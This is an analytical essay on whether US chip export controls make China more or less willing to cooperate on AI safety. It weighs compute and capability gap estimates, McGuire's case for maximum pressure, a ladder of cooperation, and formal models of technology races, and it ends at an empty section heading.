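# Whether technology denial makes China more or less willing to cooperate on AI safety

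## Chip controls, AI safety cooperation and the question between them

Technology denial is a state's refusal to let a rival buy, rent or build a technology. The United States has practised it against China's artificial intelligence (AI) industry since October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Over the same years, American and Chinese officials have talked on and off about dangers that AI poses to both countries, such as a terrorist group using a model to develop a biological weapon. AI safety cooperation is joint action by governments to reduce such dangers, ranging from meetings and pledges to limits that each side can check.

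Beijing has to decide how far to work with Washington on AI safety while Washington withholds the hardware that Chinese AI developers most want. Analysts disagree about whether this makes Beijing more or less willing to cooperate. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "willing", which can describe a government that sends diplomats to a meeting or one that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres.

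### What the chip controls deny

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) takes thousands of specialised chips linked in one cluster. Serving the model takes more chips as the number of users grows, and researchers need still more for experiments to find better methods. Chris McGuire, a former American official who argues for tighter controls, explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that total compute should be measured as the quality of the chips multiplied by their number. A country with worse chips can therefore compensate with more of them, up to a point.

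Developers also need less compute over time to reach a given level of capability. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to keep its lead, cites an estimate that the amount needed halves every eight months. Pushing the frontier forward still takes exponentially more compute. The report explains that a government trying to hold back a rival restricts compute first because know-how travels with people and is hard to contain, whereas chips are physical goods from a narrow supply chain, which a government can stop.

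The chip controls are American export rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The oldest controls concern extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which makers of the most advanced chips use to print circuit patterns with light of very short wavelength. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds these machines, which cost more than $100 million each. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) recounts that Washington began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which would otherwise have received its first in 2019. The rules of October 2022 restricted chipmaking tools more broadly, and Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar ones. The resulting shortage of equipment has limited China's chip output. The US Commerce Secretary told Congress that Huawei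 would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while in 2024 China had legally imported about a million chips that the American firm Nvidia had downgraded to comply with the rules.

The chips themselves are the second target, and Washington has extended its rules as Chinese firms found new ways to get computing power. After the 2022 rules cut off direct sales of the best models, Chinese firms placed orders through overseas affiliates. Washington blocked that in 2023, and many of them then rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Since November 2026 the controls have covered renting too. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a supplier now needs an American licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese-owned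 firms more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt, and the rule as first written does not cover data centres inside the United States.

Some of the shortage is Beijing's own choice. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Washington has approved sales of the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip, but China has in effect blocked its import so that local firms will buy domestic chips. China also still gets access to a good deal of the hardware it is denied. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented computing supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at about a fifth of the total but a third of the compute fit for training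 the most advanced models, and warns that its numbers are illustrative. On the Institute for Progress figures, more than two-fifths of China's AI compute has come by routes that Washington either forbids or has just begun to license. The controls of the past four years were thus much looser in practice than on paper, which matters when judging their effects from the record.

### How far behind China is

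In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the two presidents met in Beijing in 2026, McGuire put China eight months behind the United States and forecast that it would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. His figures need checking against others because he led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council and now argues for "maximum pressure".

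The eight months match a finding by CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had yet tested, on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber security and mathematics. It analysed the results with a statistical method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. DeepSeek's model came out close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model appeared level with American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because it fixed its benchmarks in advance and included two sets of questions that developers could not have trained on, though CAISI also belongs to a government with an interest in the result.

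Organisations outside the American government have reached similar estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability, finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the start of 2026, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. On cyber skills alone, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared two freely downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed frontier models. The Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, found a lag of six to seven months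 for the later GLM-5.3.

Other measures don't express the lag in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, reports that Kimi K3, a model the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released in July 2026, reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. McGuire told Froman in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that the joint assessment put K3 about six months behind on cyber skills, but the published assessment contains no such figure. He also put China's general lag at six to eight months.

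Newspapers often report the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage of test scores, which can make it look very small. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a 2.7% difference between the two countries' top models, based on Stanford University's AI Index. In October 2026 Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. About a month later, the leading Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the leading American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That index had just changed its method, and the Americans had just released new models.

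The gap in CAISI's own results varies by test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 46% on a set of abstract puzzles, against 79%. Strong models bunch together near the top of an easy test, so a small percentage gap may reflect the test more than the distance between the two countries. The estimates in months are the better guide, and they centre on six to eight. The new rule on rented computing, along with American firms' efforts to stop rivals from copying their models, may widen the gap to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware.

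McGuire's 2% is a different measure, the computing power that China *produces*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, which would put China at about 6% of the American total, three times the production figure. Both figures can be right because much of the computing power Chinese firms use comes from chips made abroad. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

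The gap in capability is only half a year despite a sixteenfold difference in compute, partly because followers can copy, which takes fewer resources than discovery. ChinaTalk lists the advantage of moving second, the possible theft of models, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls can constrain a whole industry more than any single training run. A Chinese laboratory may get enough chips to train one excellent model but lack the chips to serve it to millions of customers. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after it released its R1 model in 2025, presumably for that reason, as AI Frontiers notes. China's best models are thus only months behind, but its capacity to deploy them widely is much further behind.

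The gap that affects Beijing's willingness to cooperate is the one its leaders perceive, not the actual one. They may believe CAISI's figure of eight months or DeepSeek's figure of two. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese firm would match the best American model of that time by early 2027, the head of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai replied that it would not take that long.

### Two claims about what denial does

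On one view, denial makes China more willing to cooperate. A lagging state can neither match the leader's systems nor be sure of resisting them, so it has much to gain from rules that bind the leader and comparatively little to lose by accepting rules itself. This incentive grows as the gap widens. China would see little reason to slow down if it expected to catch up, but if it were falling further behind, it would want limits on American AI and might accept limits of its own in return. This is why McGuire recommends tighter controls as a route to an eventual agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, thinks it a mistake to treat AI as a weapon for arms controllers to count and cap, but it describes the same incentive. It says China knows that it is behind and gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up.

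On the other view, denial makes China less willing to cooperate. States keep to shared arrangements when they would lose something if the arrangement failed or the other members shut them out. Because the United States has already cut China off from its best chips, China has less to lose by staying outside and less to fear from a threat to cut it off. China also has reason to be suspicious, because the government proposing safety limits is the one that imposed the chip controls, and either would slow Chinese AI. Denial also gives Beijing a motive to hurry, to fund its own supply of chips and to found international bodies that Washington does not lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* and other critiques of the controls object to an American story in which whoever first reaches something like human-level general AI wins everything. A government that believes its rival thinks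 this way has reason to doubt any offer of mutual restraint.

### A ladder of willingness

Willingness comes in degrees. A vocabulary from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, helps to sort them. They call it coordination when parties acknowledge shared views or pursue the same goal separately, collaboration when they pursue it jointly, and cooperation when they do either. For governments the range divides further, into a ladder on which each rung asks a state to give up more than the one below:

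1. Talking. Officials meet and describe what worries them, as American and Chinese officials did in Geneva in May 2024.
2. Making pledges. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.
3. Sharing information, such as test results, reports of accidents or safety techniques. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation.
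4. Accepting limits on what one's own laboratories or armed forces may do. The nuclear powers' Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an example.
5. Accepting verification, which means letting others check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory.

The rungs are ordered by how much a state gives up at each, and a state can skip rungs. The fourth rung includes two very different kinds of limit. A ceiling is set at or above the leader's level, so it binds the leader first and lets the lagging state catch up. A freeze holds each state at its current level, which preserves the gap. A lagging state might gladly sign a ceiling but reject a freeze outright, so recording only that it "accepted limits" or "refused limits" would be misleading.

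A state may be willing to cooperate on AI safety but unable to. It may want to exchange safety techniques but have none that the other side lacks, or it may want verification when nobody has yet invented a method that both sides trust. Its partner may also decline. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a leading state may avoid cooperation for fear of helping its rival catch up. If talks fail for that reason, the failure is not evidence about the lagging state's willingness.

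Denying China chips can also change what it asks for in return for cooperation, even if it changes nothing else, because China can ask for the chips it cannot buy. A government may accept limits for nothing, accept them only in exchange for chips, or refuse them on any terms. Diplomats call it linkage when a state makes cooperation on one issue depend on how another is settled.

Governments regulate AI to protect consumers, keep order or control what people read, and would do so even if no other country existed. These domestic safety rules may make the world safer, but they count as cooperation only if a government adopts them as part of some understanding with other states.

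The first of three hypothetical governments attends every round of talks and asks for chips each time. Judged by attendance alone, it is an ideal partner. McGuire describes the 2024 Geneva meeting in similar terms. He says the Americans sent technical experts with a list of shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. His account gives only one side, and the behaviour he describes has two possible explanations. The state may have attended only to ask for chips, in which case its willingness to cooperate does not rise above the lowest rung. Or the request may have been an opening bid, and a state that would accept real limits in exchange for concessions is willing in a sense that matters a great deal. The meeting alone cannot show which explanation is right. Someone would have to make the offer, or at least sound it out.

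A government that pledges never to do something it had no plan to do reaches the second rung without giving anything up. Its signature has some value, since a rival may have been unsure of its plans and now has a text to hold it to. But the signature is weak evidence of willingness to cooperate, because a government opposed to every form of restraint could also have signed. The 2024 nuclear pledge may be partly of this kind. McGuire thinks it is sensible and important, but not a template for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI.

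The last government refuses every invitation but regulates its own laboratories strictly, testing models before release and closing firms that cut corners. It has no place on the ladder, which measures cooperation rather than safety, yet it may have done more to prevent a disaster than the other two together. If it later signed a treaty that copied its existing rules, it would have to change almost nothing. An observer who had not looked at its domestic law would think it had become much more willing to cooperate, and might credit whatever foreign pressure was in force at the time.

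Technology denial could make China more willing to cooperate in some ways and less willing in others. It could make China keener to hold talks, where it can ask for relief. It could also raise China's interest in a ceiling, which would hold back the United States first, but lower its interest in a freeze, which would make China's disadvantage permanent.

Denial probably makes China less willing to share information, because doing so could expose breaches of the chip controls. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips located in Thailand, as McGuire told Froman. If that is true, Moonshot could not describe the training run to American safety officials without giving them evidence for further enforcement. Verification would make this problem worse, since inspectors checking on training in a data centre would also see whose chips it uses. China might therefore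 respond to denial by proposing talks and global rules more eagerly while guarding its laboratories more closely, and analysts on both sides could cite this behaviour as evidence for their view.

### Compared with what

The effect of technology denial is the difference between what China does under the controls and what it would have done without them, which nobody can observe. If Beijing signed a modest safety agreement while the controls were in force, supporters would say that pressure worked, while critics would say that Beijing would have signed sooner and agreed to more without it. The agreement would be consistent with both claims.

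Researchers who study hardware face the same difficulty but can partly overcome it. AI Frontiers estimates that if no one had blocked the sale of EUV machines, SMIC would probably have bought many, received more state money, and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. ChinaTalk's model of the rule on rented computing similarly estimates how much later Chinese firms reach a given level of compute than they would have without the rule. In the model, every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. Both estimates extend measurable trends, but there is no comparable trend for willingness to cooperate.

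Comparing the years before and after October 2022 does not help either, because the two governments had hardly dealt with each other on AI safety before then. AI became a topic for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents only in 2023, Bucknall and colleagues write, and the dialogue in Geneva followed a year later. Almost all the advances in AI that gave the governments something to discuss also came after the controls began, so the increase in talks since 2022 is not evidence that denial encourages them. Bucknall and colleagues offer one longer data series, on academics, in which Chinese researchers have been the Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety since 2017. But their chart leaves out 2023 and 2024 as incomplete, so it ends about when the controls began.

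Some of China's conduct may also have causes that predate the chip controls. McGuire stresses Beijing's long refusal to negotiate substantive arms control with the United States. If Beijing's caution about AI limits has the same cause, the controls did not create it and lifting them would not remove it. The analyst Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general tool for industry and services and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If Chan is right, a limit on only the most ambitious projects would barely restrict what Beijing wants to do, with or without the controls. Its agreement to such a limit would therefore be weak evidence about their effect.

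"Without denial" can mean a world in which the United States never restricted chips or chipmaking machines, where SMIC is a giant and Chinese developers have all the compute they can pay for. This is the comparison needed to judge the 2022 decision. For deciding what to do next, the phrase has to mean the present world with the controls lifted, in which Beijing has already spent years paying for substitutes and drawing conclusions about American intentions.

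Denial also affects China in two ways. It changes how far behind China is, and it is an unfriendly act by the state China would negotiate with. People who expect denial to make China more willing to cooperate rely on the size of the gap, while those who expect the opposite rely mainly on the act and what Beijing infers from it. A country can also lag for reasons of its own, as China did for decades in nuclear weapons, and its conduct then is evidence of how a gap affects cooperation, with much less grievance involved.

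It is uncertain whether the controls have changed the gap much. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that they had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. RAND had judged two months earlier that they had substantially slowed both. Anthropic, an American laboratory that competes with the Chinese ones, calls the controls a great success and says that talent, loopholes and distillation have kept Chinese models close. If AI Frontiers is nearer the truth, Beijing has so far endured the controls without falling much further behind. Any souring of relations that critics predict would then have had four years to appear, while the incentive that supporters describe would scarcely have been present. McGuire's own figures also suggest that this incentive has been weak. He thinks China believes it can overcome the present eight-month gap, and he expects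 a change of heart only if the gap reaches eighteen to twenty-four months, which he thinks far stricter controls could achieve.

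## The argument that a state behind gains from limiting the leader

The argument that technology denial makes China more willing to cooperate has four premises:

1. The lagging state fears what the leader could do with its lead.
2. An agreement would slow the leader.
3. Denial lowers the lagging state's chance of catching up.
4. As that chance falls, racing loses value for the lagging state, until an agreement is worth more to it.

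If all four hold, denial makes the lagging state more willing to accept limits. The argument also assumes that denial lowers the value of racing for that state more than it lowers the value of an agreement, since it could lower both.

### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

McGuire, once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia, has made the most explicit recent version of this argument. He advised President Trump to create the conditions for a later safety agreement rather than seek one at the 2026 Beijing summit.

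McGuire accepts that the two countries share some dangers and will eventually have to cooperate on them, but he thinks Beijing worries much more about falling further behind the United States. He argues that it has long asked for a safety dialogue because it hopes to obtain technology through one. In his view, it would almost certainly reject any measure that seriously limited its ability to catch up, and if it did sign, nobody could verify that it was complying. He considers an effective agreement unattainable as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisals for breaking its word.

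He sees three ways for Washington to change this:

- It could loosen the chip controls, as Beijing asks, and let China catch up. It would then have to hope that China kept its promises and did not turn its new capabilities against the United States.
- It could apply "maximum pressure", closing the loopholes through which Chinese firms buy American chips, rent them, smuggle them or make their own with American tools.
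- It could leave its policy alone and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. McGuire says that American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before that crisis, and that nine months after it the two governments agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China's leaders have no comparable experience to draw on.

McGuire argues that pressure is the only responsible choice, because loosening export controls would rely on China's goodwill and waiting would risk a disaster. He thinks that if Beijing saw the American lead growing rapidly towards two years, and regarded American AI as a profound threat to its security, it would probably welcome negotiations that put even modest limits on American systems. China would have little leverage in those negotiations, but it would be more likely to comply with the result, because it would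 expect the United States to use its better models to detect cheating and impose painful penalties. In the meantime, the two governments could talk, provided they discussed only safety and not export controls. He compares this with the Cold War, when neither superpower helped the other to build nuclear weapons.

His historical example is weak support for using pressure. A shared scare brought Washington and Moscow to an agreement in 1963, and he offers no case in which a widening technological gap had the same effect. He also reports that leading Chinese military strategists think arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union, which suggests that Beijing would be wary of negotiating while behind. His list of options does not include offering to ease the controls in exchange for limits that inspectors could check. Nor does he say which limits Washington would accept on its own systems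 once it was two years ahead.

McGuire sees China's interest in limits as an opening for an eventual agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy sees the same interest but opposes counting and capping AI altogether. Such opposition is a problem for his plan in the United States, because the more eagerly a lagging China asked for limits, the more some Americans would suspect a trick.

### Ceilings, freezes and cuts

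Whether a lagging state gains from an agreement depends on what the agreement limits. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the lagging state has 40. A ceiling at 100 stops the leader at once and lets the lagging state more than double its compute. A freeze keeps them at 100 and 40. If each side gives up half, they end at 50 and 20.

The halving takes 50 units from the leader and 20 from the lagging state, so the leader could present it as generous. But the ratio stays at two and a half to one. A lagging state that fears what the leader's systems can do, such as breaking into any bank or power station, might welcome the cut. If it mainly fears being the weaker of the two, it has given up 20 units that its factories and hospitals could have used, and its relative position has not improved.

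A lagging state would naturally ask for a ceiling, and a leader would offer a freeze. Both could sincerely favour limits on AI and still fail to agree on any. They might compromise, with the leader stopping at 100 and the lagging state at 70. Denial weakens the lagging state's bargaining position, which pushes its likely limit towards 40. McGuire's remark that China would have little leverage amounts to the same point.

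Denial also makes a ceiling less valuable to China, because permission to reach 100 is of little use to a state that cannot buy the chips to get there. If Washington agreed to a ceiling but kept its chip controls, China would face something close to a freeze for as long as the controls worked. It would still gain something, because without the agreement the leader might go on to 200 and then 400. McGuire is counting on that gain. But China would gain more from a ceiling it could reach, and on the estimate that the United States has sixteen times China's compute, the real starting point is nearer 100 to 6 than 100 to 40.

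In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind a leader that has halted completely. In his main scenario, the follower takes about twelve months to catch up. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up methods the leader has already found. Gan's calibration attributes 81% of the follower's initial progress to diffusion, which slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months. Gan's figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he says they are not estimates of any country's capabilities. Still, they show how strongly the value of limiting the leader depends on the follower's access to chips.

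These examples measure compute, but governments worry about capability. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as in the estimate quoted earlier, a state frozen at 40 units could do in about eleven months what takes 100 units today. A freeze on compute would therefore keep the two sides' compute in proportion while both sides' models improved, so a state that feared the leader's best systems would still see them get better.

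### A worked example

The numbers below illustrate the trade-off between racing and agreeing. They are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose China values leading in AI at 100 and trailing an American leader under no limits at 20. The effort of racing lowers its payoff by 5. An agreement is worth 40 to China, less 3 because it does not fully trust the other side, or 37. If China has a 40% chance of catching up and taking the lead, racing is worth 40% of 100 plus 60% of 20, minus 5, or 47. That is more than the 37 from an agreement, so China races.

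Now suppose denial cuts China's chance of catching up to 20%. Racing is then worth 20 plus 16 minus 5, or 31, so the agreement, at 37, is the better choice. This is the simplest form of the argument for denial. China switches to the agreement when its chance of catching up falls below 27.5%.

The example has so far left out denial's effect on the agreement itself. China might value an agreement less if it expected to stay cut off from chips under it, and it might trust the American proposal less. If the agreement's value drops from 40 to 36 and the deduction for distrust rises from 3 to 8, the agreement is worth 28 after that deduction and China races again. China would now agree only if its chance of catching up were below about 16%.

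| Case | Chance of catching up | Value of racing | Value of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 40% | 47 | 37 |
| Denial affects only the chance of catching up | 20% | 31 | 37 |
| Denial also sours the agreement | 20% | 31 | 28 |
| As above, and racing costs 10 instead of 5 | 20% | 26 | 28 |
| Sour agreement, racing costs 5, trailing is worth 10 instead of 20 | 20% | 23 | 28 |

In the example, denial lowers the value of racing by 16 points. Racing started 10 points ahead of the agreement, so denial succeeds only if it lowers the agreement's value by less than 6 points. In the soured case, the agreement loses 9 points, so denial fails.

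Supporters of denial can point to the last two rows. Denial makes racing more expensive, because China has to pay for its own chip industry and use worse hardware. It also makes trailing more frightening, because the leader is further ahead. Either change is enough here to make the agreement the better choice again. McGuire relies mostly on the fear of trailing. But if China finds trailing more frightening, it may also be more afraid to sign an agreement that leaves it behind, which would make the agreement less valuable too. The example doesn't show which effect is larger, but it does show that an analyst has to estimate how much denial damages the agreement as well as China's prospects. McGuire's case deals almost entirely with China's prospects.

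### What formal race models find about the gap

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of technology races, and several account for how far apart the rivals are. None was written to judge the chip controls, and their findings depend a good deal on their assumptions.

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), published in *AI and Society* in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival succeeds, so at an enmity of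 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the safety level is 0.8. To overtake, the second team would have to drop its own safety to just below 0.4, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.8 times 0.5, which is also 0.4, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team would gain by overtaking it.

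A wider lead makes the race safer in this model, which seems to favour denial, but denial probably changes the enmity too. If it widened the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 and left the enmity at 0.5, the leader could be perfectly safe. If it also raised the enmity to 1, the safety level would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 50%. The model contains no treaties, so Armstrong and colleagues show when a leader can be careful without anyone's agreement, but not when a lagging state will ask for limits or keep to them. They also treat the race as a single choice, so nobody falls behind or catches up during it.

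*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) comes closer to the question. It is a preliminary draft hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute where Stafford worked. In its model, two states decide in each period whether to do research, which costs money and may bring a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches a breakthrough that gives it a lasting advantage and imposes a lasting cost on the other.

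The two states can agree that the lagging state will stop its own research and that the leader will share an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the agreement, both go back to acting independently. Under the agreement, the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first, the lagging state gains knowledge without doing the research, and fewer accidents happen because only one state is experimenting.

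Stafford and Trager find that the gap's effect on this bargain depends on how valuable everyday advances in AI are. If they are not very valuable, a state that falls far enough behind gives up racing, with or without a bargain. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect, and it is roughly what McGuire expects. If everyday advances are more valuable, and the breakthrough matters a great deal, the two states can avoid a race only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their numerical examples, the lagging state breaks the bargain when it is one discovery behind, because it might still win. When it is two behind, both states keep the bargain. When it is three or more behind, the leader breaks the bargain, because it is no longer worried enough about the lagging state to go on sharing. If everyday advances are valuable enough, the states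 race whatever the gap.

Stafford and Trager's historical evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. They argue that the superpowers conceded this help partly because several of those states could have built a bomb within a few years. Some scholars dispute that the treaty was a bargain of this kind. Swango, for example, argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it had made no commitment to help the states that renounced nuclear weapons.

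In Stafford and Trager's model, a state too close to the leader will not agree to stop, which supports half of McGuire's argument. The model undermines the other half because the lagging state accepts limits in exchange for the leader's technology, which denial withholds. They count simply refraining from export controls as a way of sharing technology.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a result that is an even greater problem for McGuire's argument. It models two states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all economically relevant work. Each state chooses once whether to pause or race. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which harms everyone. The model has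 four possible outcomes: both states prefer to pause, both race, both prefer to pause only if they trust each other, or the leader pauses while the lagging state races, which the paper calls Subversion.

Their formulas show how bad a loss of control must seem before each state will pause, if the other pauses. Take a winner-takes-all race in which capability largely decides the winner. At parity, each state pauses if it considers a loss of control at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state has a small lead, enough to win 73% of the time when both pause, its threshold falls to about 0.4, while the lagging state's rises to 2.8. The lagging state can raise its chance of winning from 27% to 62% by racing while the leader pauses. The leader would gain less by racing and already has more to lose. So in this model a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the lagging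 state less willing.

This seems to contradict the Hopeless Laggard effect, but the difference comes mostly from one assumption. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing has no downside except the risk of catastrophe, whereas Stafford and Trager add a separate penalty for racing. When the gap is very wide, the lagging state in the Roussel model still prefers to race, but racing raises its chance of winning only from under 1% to about 3%. A moderate penalty would cancel so small a gain. Together, the models suggest that a lagging state becomes more tempted to race as the gap opens and gives up only once the gap is very wide. If so, denial that widens the gap modestly could make China less willing to accept limits, even if widening it enormously would make China more willing.

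### Would the leader still want limits?

McGuire's plan requires two governments to sign an agreement, but it gives the leading one a reason to lose interest. A leader two years ahead has less to fear from its rival and gives up more by limiting its own systems. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader itself breaks the agreement when the gap is too wide.

The paper also examines an arrangement in which the leader pays the lagging state not to do research. The gap grows while the payments continue, until the lagging state can no longer race effectively and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The lagging state can foresee this and prefers to break the deal before that point. The leader anticipates this too, so in some cases the deal collapses before it starts. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the lagging state can always go back to racing if the leader stops sharing.

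This is a serious problem for maximum pressure. McGuire explains how Washington could punish a Chinese violation, but a China held two years behind could do little about an American one. Beijing would have to believe that the United States would keep limiting itself for years after it stopped needing China's restraint. An agreement would slow the leader only if the leader kept to it, and pressure removes the leader's main reason to do so.

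One reply is that a leader can want limits for reasons unrelated to its rival's strength. In the Stafford and Trager model, if accidents in the lagging state are costly enough to both, the leader keeps the bargain no matter how wide the gap. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something similar in a model without a bargain. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is great enough, both firms racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium. The leader stops at a chosen distance above the safe level and waits, while the follower races to catch up.

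That pattern amounts to a limit the leader imposes on itself. This is good for safety, but it weakens the claim that denial gives China a reason to sign. A lagging state that expects the leader to stop anyway can keep racing and benefit from the leader's limit without accepting one of its own. If the danger is low, the leader in this model keeps racing, and a lagging state has no reason to expect the leader to agree to stop.

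### Would the lagging state gamble instead?

A government that sees its chances of catching up fall might take more risks, such as skipping safety tests or deploying systems it does not understand. Because these shortcuts raise those chances, racing would be worth more to it than in the worked example.

A little experimental evidence supports this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched 338 people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice increased the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead.

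The finding deserves less weight than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk makes people more careful and whether people's general attitude to risk predicts their choices, and the data supported neither idea. They looked at race position afterwards, and its effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. People were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and this predicted their choices better than race position did, which suggests that the leader's own conduct could matter as much as its lead. The participants were also volunteers risking a game payment, so their choices are weak evidence of what a government would do.

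*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives some reason to worry less. In its model, a lagging state that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, and the same holds when the two rivals are only moderately hostile. The paper contrasts these cases with a highly adversarial relationship. The case for denial is therefore stronger if China is far behind and weaker if denial makes the relationship more hostile, which is the same tension as in the Armstrong model. A later section examines the evidence on whether China is racing harder under the controls.

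### Would it simply wait?

The third premise concerns China's actual chance of catching up, but China's decisions depend on how likely its leaders think they are to catch up. McGuire himself thinks Beijing expects to overcome the present gap, so Washington would have to change that expectation as well as limit what Chinese firms can buy.

Denial may lower China's chances this year while pushing it to build chip factories that raise them later. If Beijing sees the gap as temporary, it has a reason to stall in negotiations. In the earlier example, denial cut China's chance to 20%. If Beijing expects its own chips to bring the chance back to 40% in a few years, racing will then be worth 47, against 37 for an agreement today. Waiting is the better choice unless Beijing discounts the future by more than about a fifth over that period, or fears what an unrestrained leader might do in the meantime.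 This is why supporters of denial care so much about closing loopholes quickly.

Supporters can answer that states do sometimes recognise a lost race. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2024) notes that a state may learn it is far behind and choose to cede the prize, which lowers the risk of disaster. But estimates of the gap conflict, and Beijing can choose which to believe. A state that cedes the prize may also have no reason to agree to limits, because it can stop spending or concentrate on uses of AI that need no frontier model without a treaty.

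### Would it sign and cheat?

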